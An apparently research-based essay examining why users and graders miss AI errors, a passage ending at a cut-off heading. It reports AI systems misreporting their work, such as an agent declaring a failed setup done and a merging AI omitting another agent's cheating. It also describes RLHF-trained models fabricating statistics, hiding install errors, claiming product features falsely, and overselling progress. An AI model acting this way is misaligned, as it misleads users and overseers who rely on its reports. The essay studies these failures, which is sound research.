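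Some of the loss in accuracy came from what people typed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. But even when the model named a relevant condition, roughly half of the users' final answers didn't include one. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing care.

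The trial also measured how well participants told correct suggestions from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points.

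Unlike Shekar and colleagues' readers, these people could ask follow-up questions, but they still had no outcome to learn from. In the most extreme case, two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Anyone who saw both replies would know that one had to be wrong, but each user saw only their own. A real patient who followed the wrong advice might well learn that it was wrong, but too late for that to help.

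Newer models may make fewer errors, but Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether this would help real users as much as it helps on medical exams. They chose common conditions for their study, so users might do better or worse with rare ones.

### Errors that someone else finds

Medical errors are hard to spot without medical knowledge, but anyone with a legal database can check whether a court case exists. Lawyers and litigants still keep filing citations to invented cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about such filings kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content that an AI made up. Charlotin reported 1,352 cases in April 2026, and the vendor Vaquill (2026) reported that the list had 2,184 by 12 October, including 1,492 in the United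 States.

In these cases, the person who used the AI either didn't check the citation or didn't act on what they found, and the court established the error. An invented case doesn't affect the lawyer who cites it until someone tries to read it. Judges and opposing parties look up citations, and when they find an invented one, the consequences for the lawyer are serious. A person who uses the same chatbot to write a letter to a neighbour has no reader who checks it in this way.

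The list can't show how often users miss invented citations. It leaves out users who found a fake case and deleted it before filing, and users whose fake cases no court noticed. Charlotin says the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger. The count could be growing because of more errors, more use of AI or greater suspicion among judges.

Users of specialist legal tools still need to check the answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still made things up 17% to 33% of the time. It also describes a recent state court rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule gives lawyers a reason to look up even citations that seem right.

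### Judging how much the AI helped

People can also misjudge how useful an AI is even when they catch all its errors. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. It covered 246 tasks and used the AI models available between February and June 2025. The developers picked tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

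*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) recounts that developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. They misjudged how their time compared with doing the same task without AI, which no developer can observe once the task is finished. They may still have caught every mistake in the AI's code and lost the time fixing it, so the result doesn't show that they failed to notice bad code. METR could estimate the difference in time only by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the averages. So even for experts who can test whether their code runs, the time an AI saves is close to a credence quality, meaning one that users can't judge even after using the product.

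The 19% figure describes early 2025, and METR has since had trouble updating it. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) estimated that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

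METR calls the data behind these estimates an "unreliable signal" in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the experiment may have missed the people and tasks that gained most from it. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR thinks the AI of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, perhaps by much more than the estimates suggest. Bowley warns against reading the new numbers as proof of an 18% gain.

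If the experiment can no longer measure the gain, developers can be asked to estimate it, but they may overestimate it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind the earlier gap between what developers felt and what the trial measured. If so, knowing that people overestimate AI's help leads them to give lower estimates. The staff may also do work that AI helps with less, and nobody measured whether their estimates were more accurate.

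### Users who notice and say nothing

Reporting, the last step in the chain, is the easiest to study at scale because companies and researchers can search conversations for complaints. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign of a problem, while in 12% the failure was visible and 9% were mixed.

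These numbers measure users' silence, which has several causes. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves, and a company that counts complaints would not record it. Some of these users may have recognised a useless answer and closed the window in irritation. Others may have left satisfied with false information, which is closer to what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", where the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

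Conversations with only one user message also make the share of silent failures look high, because a user who never writes again can't complain in the conversation. These conversations made up 63% of the sample. When Potts and Sudhof excluded them, the share of silent failures fell to 50%.

A second model agreed with Claude on 94% of the failure labels, but both were reading the same summary of signals, such as whether the user seemed frustrated. When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86%. No human checked the labels at anything like this scale, because judging even one conversation could take extensive research. The 63% failure rate is therefore rough. The finding that users didn't complain about most failures is less doubtful, because a complaint is easier to recognise than an error.

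To see whether newer models had the same problem, Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 of the single-message requests on four of them. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible by their definition. Only the drop in failures is very informative, because no users read the new answers and so none could object to them.

### Errors that users catch

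Visible failures were most over-represented in conversations about software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that code is easy to verify, and that many of the people asking about it are experts who are willing to push back. The data can't separate these reasons. Beginners should also catch errors if code itself makes them visible, but if catching them takes expertise, a beginner's complaints about code may be as incomplete as a patient's complaints about a diagnosis. The METR trial suggests that both ease of verification and expertise have limits, since experienced developers who could run their code still didn't know how much time they had lost.

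Users can notice some errors without special expertise because they already have the relevant knowledge. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how the image tool Playground AI, which was supposed to make an Asian student's headshot look more professional, lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see that the picture was wrong without waiting for any consequence or knowing anything about image models. The expert in Italian comics who caught a chatbot making things up relied on existing knowledge in much the same way, though fewer people have that knowledge.

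Users can also notice that an AI was wrong when it contradicts itself. In Potts and Sudhof's data, factual subjects were associated with confident errors and contradictions, and also with conversations that partly recovered from a failure. They think users may notice when two statements about a factual subject conflict, which only requires remembering what the AI wrote earlier. Creative writing, where there is no second statement to conflict with the first, had more "silent mismatches", in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's but the result is plausible enough that nobody objects.

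Feedback can help users notice that an AI is wrong. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned to discount the always-wrong assistant when they saw the correct answers, which the researchers could reveal within minutes. Users get no such feedback on most medical and legal advice. A user who does learn the outcome usually learns it for only one piece of advice, and that outcome also depends on luck and other people's decisions.

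Users without expertise can sometimes set up a check of their own. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the advice to ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The customer can then see that the part was replaced, and may be able to see whether it was broken, without knowing how to do the repair. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study appears to have done something similar with a chatbot, deliberately holding back some information about the patient and then using it to test the conditions the model suggested. Other participants steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes and reached a good result. In contrast, two participants seem to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

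## Four kinds of task, by what training can check and what users notice

How hard an AI's work is to check depends on who is checking, though people who write about the subject often rank tasks on a single scale. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), for example, counts code as easy to verify because anyone can run it, and translation as hard because checking a translation properly means translating the text again. It sets poems and paintings aside as matters of taste. But a developer who already has a professional translation of the text can score a new one almost instantly, while a traveller who can't read the language can hardly judge it at all. Someone who tells a joke soon finds out whether anyone laughs, even though there is no answer key for jokes.

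Crossing reward verifiability with user-side detectability gives four kinds of task:

| | Users usually notice a failure in time | Users usually miss a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Training can check the work** | Code that must run | A diagnosis with a known label; a translation into a language the user can't read |
| **Training can't check it well** | A joke; a long project whose failure is visible | Strategic, personal or conceptual advice |

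Both properties come in degrees, so the boundaries between the four kinds are rough. A task can also move from one kind to another when a different person uses the answer, when more time passes, or when someone builds a better tool.

### Code that must run

Suppose someone asks for a script that renames their holiday photos by date. A grader can run the script on a test folder and check whether the file names are right, and the user can do the same with their own photos.

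The same script becomes harder to judge if the user sends it to a client without running it. Some faults also take time to appear, as when a payroll program works until the first leap year. Others, such as a security hole, may never show up in ordinary use, but a scanning tool could reveal them on the first day.

One of Greenblatt's examples in the Redwood Research post belongs in this cell. He had an AI set up new development machines using an existing script. The script printed errors, but the AI reported that the task was done, and Greenblatt discovered the failure only when he began using the machines. A simple program could have caught it. The cell covers tasks that a grader could check, whether or not developers actually check them.

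### Diagnoses and translations

Training can check a diagnosis when doctors have already agreed on the answer for a practice case, and medical exams supply thousands of such cases. A patient at home has no agreed answer to check against. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on exam questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

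A doctor using the same chatbot might spot a bad suggestion at once. A patient with no medical training could discover the error from a blood test, or from a few days of worsening symptoms if treatment can wait that long.

Graders can compare an AI's translation with a professional's version. The comparison is imperfect because a sentence has many good translations, but users who can't read the result have much less to judge it by. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a neighbour. Bilingual annotators had already judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review. Participants judged 73.3% of the safe translations correctly but only 50.9% of those needing review, about what guessing would produce.

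One tool helped participants judge the translations by turning the English text into questions, translating the Spanish back into English, and showing the answers from both versions side by side. Participants who used it identified 68.7% of the bad translations, although this group had started slightly ahead of the others. Highlighting the suspect Spanish words helped much less, since participants couldn't read them.

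Which kind a task belongs to also depends on the reader. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), 325 of 333 reported errors seemed identifiable from the translated text alone. But an ordinary reader may still miss errors that a careful evaluator can identify. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 museum visitors Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. Visitors who were highly proficient in Spanish noticed every type of error. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish showed no sign of noticing any, including clumsy English that other English speakers had been able to spot.

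The visitors used each translation to choose between two pictures of places in the museum. One Spanish message said the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a decorated floor. The translation said "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes. Visitors without strong Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when a translation misled them like this, and they were no less confident.

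After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had picked the right picture. Those whose translations had misled them were less willing to use the system again than those whose translations contained harmless errors of meaning (2.90 versus 3.00 on a five-point scale). The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and a mistake led only to a wrong answer in a museum game. The result suggests that a visible consequence can alert people to an error they couldn't have found by reading.

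### Jokes and long projects

A joke for a wedding speech fails if the guests don't laugh. The speaker will notice this immediately, but a grader during training can't observe their reaction. It can check that the joke has a set-up and a punchline, or predict what an average rater would enjoy, but the groom's old school friends may have different tastes.

If the speaker prints the joke in a newsletter instead, they may never learn whether readers found it funny. If they judge it alone the week before the wedding, they have only their own taste to rely on. A developer who collected many audiences' reactions could build a better grader, as Ye and Benton did for short stories using repeated feedback from a stronger model.

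Long projects are hard to check for a different reason. *Verifiability*, a blog post on which tasks AI can learn, lists three requirements for practice: the model can start again, it can make many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one. It is impractical for a model to make many attempts at a six-month project to build and launch an online shop, even though everyone would agree that a shop that can't take orders has failed.

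The owner will notice that failure, but perhaps not soon. Greenblatt describes work with AI that seems to be going well until he later realises how little it has achieved. When the AI has just delivered a positive progress report, such a project belongs with advice, among the tasks whose failures users miss. The failure becomes noticeable once someone tries to use the product, but it doesn't count as detectable if the owner discovers it only after the money has run out. Weekly demonstrations would help the owner notice sooner and would also give a grader something to check.

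### Strategic, personal and conceptual advice

A café owner asks a chatbot whether to open a second branch, and it recommends going ahead. If the branch struggles, the owner may not be able to tell whether the cause was the advice, the rent or the new manager. Even if it does well, a different location might have done better. A grader during training has even less information, because it sees only the question and the answer.

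Personal advice has the same problem. Conceptual work, such as judging whether a philosophical argument is sound, may have no outcome to wait for, and experts may still disagree after years.

Some advice becomes easier to judge with time. If the chatbot had predicted 200 customers a day by March, the owner could count them in March, and a developer who collected such results could use them in later training. An owner who already runs ten cafés might see at once that 200 is absurd. Asking for dated predictions is simple and can help both the user and the grader check the advice, though only the parts that make predictions.

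### What each explanation predicts

An answer conceals a failure if it presents unfinished work as finished, presents a guess as established, or leaves out a problem the user would want to know about. The table compares tasks of equal difficulty and assumes that developers used the checks available to them.

| Task | Main cause | True failures | Concealment | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that must run | Performativity | Few beyond those that difficulty explains | Rare, except where tests have gaps | About most failures |
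| Code that must run | Capability shortfall | Depend on difficulty | Only where the model misjudges its work | About most failures |
| Diagnosis or translation | Performativity | Few beyond those that difficulty explains | Rare, except where the answer key has gaps | Few |
| Diagnosis or translation | Capability shortfall | Depend on difficulty and missing details | Only where the model misjudges its work | Few |
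| Joke or long project | Performativity | More than difficulty explains | Common in projects, hardly possible in a joke | Many, often late for projects |
| Joke or long project | Capability shortfall | More, for lack of practice | Only where the model misjudges its work | Many, as soon as the failure shows |
| Advice | Performativity | More than difficulty explains | Common | Few |
| Advice | Capability shortfall | More, for lack of practice and context | Only where the model misjudges its work | Few |

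The complaints column is nearly the same for both explanations, because it depends heavily on what users notice. Long projects may be an exception. If training taught a model to make its progress reports look good, its users should be pleased at first and disappointed later. A model that lacked skill but reported its difficulties honestly would disappoint them from the start. Late complaints are only weak evidence of such training, however, because an unskilled model may sincerely report progress it hasn't made.

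A failed joke is almost impossible to hide, so a model that tells bad jokes gives little evidence of concealment. It may have learned to produce the form of a joke because graders rewarded the form, or it may simply be unable to write funny ones.

### Missing checks also mean missing practice

The failures column has a worse problem, since both explanations predict more failures on uncheckable work, where models also get less practice. *Verifiability* attributes language models' uneven progress to this lack of practice. Mathematics and code improve rapidly, while creative and strategic tasks lag and depend on skills carrying over from elsewhere. Wei likewise expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify. Neither argument requires models to have learned to look successful.

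This confound remains even if researchers match tasks for difficulty. They might choose a coding problem and a strategy question that each take a human expert three hours. But the model may have been trained on thousands of similar coding problems and almost no similar strategy questions, which would make the coding problem easier for it.

Extra practice could make the two kinds of evidence conflict. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models do but is less competent at loosely specified or hard-to-check tasks. He suspects that Anthropic trained its models more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make them better at such tasks but also more inclined to oversell. His guess is based on second-hand impressions, but if it is right, the model with fewer failures would conceal more of them, and a count of failures would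 favour the wrong explanation.

*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* proposes that people can almost always get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and they can check whether it has done it. If this is true, checkable tasks can provide a baseline, because failures that persist after thorough training on a well-checked task mostly reflect missing skill. The hypothesis does not cover wildly superhuman models, and it implies little about tasks that developers could have checked but never trained on.

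Such neglected tasks could help separate the effects of practice from those of checking. An obscure kind of puzzle has an exact answer, but a model may have had no practice at finding it. If the model fails at the puzzle as often as at strategy, and admits failure as rarely, lack of practice seems enough to explain this. If it fails equally often at both but hides failure much more on strategy, performativity becomes more likely. A habit of hiding failure learned on uncheckable work could also carry over to the puzzle, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out performativity.

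### Which comparisons are fair

We learn most about training by comparing tasks where users are equally likely to notice failures. In the online shop example, an automated test can check whether the payment button works, but it can't reliably check whether the page looks cluttered. The owner can see either problem within minutes. If the owner finds many more faults in the layout than in the buttons, the difference is unlikely to come from how easily they notice each kind, though it could still come from practice.

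Researchers can also compare two tasks whose failures users usually miss, such as diagnosing an illness from a case with a known answer and advising someone whether to retire early because of that illness. Patients will report few failures in either task, so experts have to look for them. Expert review works better for the diagnosis, since experts may disagree about whether the person should retire.

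Training can check both code and translation. If equally difficult coding and translation tasks had similar failure rates but very different complaint rates, the gap would show how much users miss. But we could learn little from it about whether training rewards answers for looking right.

Code and life advice differ both in whether training can check the answers and in whether users notice mistakes, so users' silence about bad advice can hide the effect of poor grading. Comparing translations with jokes creates the opposite error. Even if both fail equally often, users will complain more about the jokes, so performativity will seem to have an effect when it may not.

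### Whether the two properties can be separated

One objection is that these comparisons will rarely be available, because whatever helps a user check an answer usually helps a grader too. Both can run code, for example. Wei's layperson can see whether a website works, and a program can load the same pages. Ki and colleagues' question table runs automatically, so a developer could use it to score translations during training. A user who reports a failure may also supply data for the next grader. If the two properties always went together, every task would resemble either code or advice, and no comparison could hold one property fixed.

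However, graders can have information that users lack, such as an answer key. *Rethinking verifiability* similarly distinguishes training problems that come with privileged information from new problems that people can verify only weakly because they have less information. For example, a model can train on thousands of diagnosed cases and then advise a patient no doctor has seen.

Users see consequences that graders never see. For example, the wedding guests don't laugh, or the new shop can't take orders. Developers can collect data on some of these consequences later, but they would have to work out which answer was responsible, and by then they may be training a different model.

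Better checking during training can even make answers harder for people to check. According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, training strong models only to get the right answer can make their solutions harder to understand. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing these solutions as when assessing less optimised ones.

The objection is still partly right, because broad domains such as "coding" and "life advice" tend to differ in both properties, and new tools can erase a difference that existed a year earlier. Researchers therefore need to choose individual tasks and measure, for each one, what the grader could check and what actual users noticed.

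## Whether training makes wrong answers harder to notice

How readily users notice a wrong answer depends on the task and on who uses the answer, and it may also depend on how developers trained the model. A grader that misses an error rewards the answer anyway, so training could favour the errors that people are worst at spotting. Two models could then fail equally often at the same task, yet users would complain less about the one whose errors are harder to notice.

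### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of raters' sight, but the standard theory of RLHF assumes that raters see everything a model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training rewards when raters see only part of the work, such as a log.

In their model, G is the true value of what the agent did. The rater guesses from the log what probably happened, and estimates the value from that guess. Call this estimate G_obs. When the rater compares two logs, A and B, the chance that they prefer A is

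P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the log that looks better. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to raise G_obs, regardless of the effect on G.

The rater overestimates the work when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with one that does the job as well as possible. The trained agent shows *deceptive inflation* if the rater overestimates its work more on average and the work looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates its work less on average but the agent does the job worse.

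In Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of the researchers, Emmons illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is sweeping the dirt under the couch, and overjustification is repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him working. Emmons stresses that neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

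The paper's main example is an agent that installs CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics cards. The agent can run the installation normally, run it with a short addition to the command that discards error messages, or skip it. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the addition. A failed one leaves an error message if the agent ran it normally, and nothing if the agent discarded the errors. Skipping the installation also leaves nothing, so a rater who sees an empty log has to guess whether the installation failed or the agent skipped it.

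Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a skipped installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −10, because the user will later have to work out what went wrong. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they value the log at 0.2 × −10 = −2, which overestimates each hidden failure by 8 points. Since −2 is better than the −4 for a visible error, training favours hiding errors. It stops doing so once the rater thinks the chance is above 40%, because an empty log then scores lower than a visible error.

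Making the rater more suspicious does not always improve the agent's behavior. In one of the paper's simulations, the rater was 90% sure that an empty log hid a failure. Skipping the CUDA installation would have been better, but it also left an empty log, so the agent learned to install CUDA openly instead. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater is too suspicious when no message appears, the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read.

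Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the agent is the best possible one by the rater's estimates. If that agent is not also the best by true value, it must show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly best agent that the rater's estimates would not have selected.

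The proof doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. It also doesn't imply that training always hides failures, since overjustification gives people more evidence about the work. Users' suspicion can also change after release. A user who learns that an agent discards error messages will trust its empty logs less, much as Ruthenis stopped being impressed by Deep Research's summaries.

### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

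*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct experiment with real people on whether training makes wrong answers harder to notice. It distinguishes three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic score that RLHF trains on, which imitates such a person.

In the reading task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one version on a task-specific reward that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward learned from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to coding problems that came with an average of 34 tests.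 To earn the training reward, a program had to pass only the two easiest, because programmers in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The researchers then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, they hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For programming, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

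| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements of all kinds, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements of all kinds, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
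| Change in overall approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The first two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the difference. Evaluators didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540).

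Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure helped evaluators find the error.

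Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase. For the reading task, however, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model wasn't rewarded for writing better arguments. Evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

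### The dispute over the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally planned to build on this work. When they repeated the reading experiment, each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model published by Wen and colleagues already answered B in 88.5% of cases. The three then examined the code and published their findings on ICLR Blogposts in 2026 as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*.

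They found that the training program had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500 tokens each. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, which scored the arguments, was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real. Because the model being trained usually lacked the information to determine the answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach the model little except how to argue.

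This criticism applies to both reading rewards. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would also be harder to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment that used the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the grader, switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Accuracy now rose with the training reward, so they found no sign of *reward hacking*, which is when a model raises its score without doing the intended task better.

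They also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again and hid them from the grader. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but not all of the original fall in accuracy. The new model or the new instructions must also have mattered, but the team lacked the computing time to find out which.

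The ICLR Blogposts re-examination accepts that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Its three researchers consider this clearly true in theory and say it has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. But they argue that the experiment shows little about how often it happens when developers train on hired raters' judgements, and that the experiment's faults probably inflated the numbers.

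Wen and colleagues replied that they had never instructed or rewarded their models to deceive people. They said they had hidden the passage from the grader on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long text for every answer. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, so shortened inputs are common. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

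The reply gives a better reason for hiding the passage from the grader than for hiding most of it from the model. A hurried rater may well skip the passage, but limits on raters don't explain why the model should see only a tenth of it. With both restrictions, the experiment resembles a chatbot advising the café owner on a second branch when neither the chatbot nor the grader has seen the café's accounts. The result is therefore more relevant to advice than to reading comprehension, for which a developer could supply the full text.

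The corrected experiment also leaves the main question open, because nobody showed the model's answers to human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and people might find them more convincing than before, less convincing, or about the same. Chandna and colleagues measured reward hacking by the model's accuracy, but a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

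The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it, and they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened texts explained most of the effect. But it comes from ten students, and the average increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### A model that knew the right answer

In the reading experiment, the model often couldn't have known that its answer was wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had the facts. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

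In a simulated shop, an AI assistant helped customers who could see prices but not features. The researchers either told the assistant whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, such as 5G, or left this unspecified. They compared its claims before and after RLHF aimed at satisfying customers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| What the assistant had been told | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | Claimed it, after RLHF | Expressed uncertainty, before RLHF | Expressed uncertainty, after RLHF |
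|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| It doesn't have the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

To check whether the model had become confused about the products, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave each answer. These probabilities changed much less than its claims to customers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly kept track of the truth but become less committed to reporting it. This is evidence against a capability shortfall, since the model could give the right answer and had given it more often before training.

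The experiment measured what the assistant claimed and didn't test whether customers noticed false claims. A false claim about 5G is easy to discover once the phone arrives. The loss of expressed uncertainty matters more for detection, because a customer has a reason to check the product page before paying when the assistant says it doesn't know. After training, the assistant had almost stopped saying so.

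The models were small, the shop was simulated, and another AI classified the claims. The training also rewarded the assistant for a customer's immediate satisfaction, before the customer could have discovered a missing feature. The assistant might have learned something different if the reward had come after delivery.

### Training for persuasion

If approval rewards persuasive answers, rewarding persuasion directly should show how that pressure affects accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* with 76,977 participants in the UK, who discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' opinions after the conversation with a control group's, on a 100-point scale of agreement.

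Researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.32 points. The effect of a small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

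The chosen replies contained more claims that someone could check. The reward model added 1.15 such claims per conversation. Instructing a model to rely on information had a larger effect. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI and professional fact-checkers to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. The reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so it was not designed to favor a true claim over an equally persuasive false one.

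More claims also take longer to check. At two minutes per claim, checking 25 would take 50 minutes, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. But participants weren't asked to find errors, so the study can't show that individual false claims became harder to spot. It also used a goal that ordinary assistants don't have. The same selection method added only 0.63 points on average for commercial models that developers had already trained heavily, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

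### AI reviewers who believe the write-up

Developers and users increasingly ask a second AI to check the first one's work. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that these reviewers give a reasonable picture of straightforward work, but that other AIs' write-ups sometimes mislead them. Occasionally a reviewer missed cheating even though he had told it to look for that exact kind. Reviewers also often accepted excuses, such as running out of time when there was no time limit.

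Greenblatt once had several AI agents work separately on a task that required raising a numerical score, then asked another AI to describe and merge their approaches. One agent had blatantly cheated to get its high score. The merging AI didn't point this out, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combined result. When he asked it about cheating, it immediately confirmed that the agent had cheated. A careful reader could have worked this out from the details in its summary, but nothing there would have alerted someone reading quickly.

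Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings sometimes correlated poorly with real progress, partly because agents that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately when its agents had run their own reviews during the work. He suspects that repeated reviews push the work towards whatever satisfies reviewers. If so, problems can become harder to notice during a single project, even without further training.

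These are one user's observations, mainly of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt attributes the problem partly to reviewers being "surprisingly gullible", which would be a weakness of the reviewer, not evidence of how developers trained the worker. Unlike Wen and colleagues, he didn't compare the same model before and after training, so his view that training is to blame is a guess.

### How much of the problem training causes

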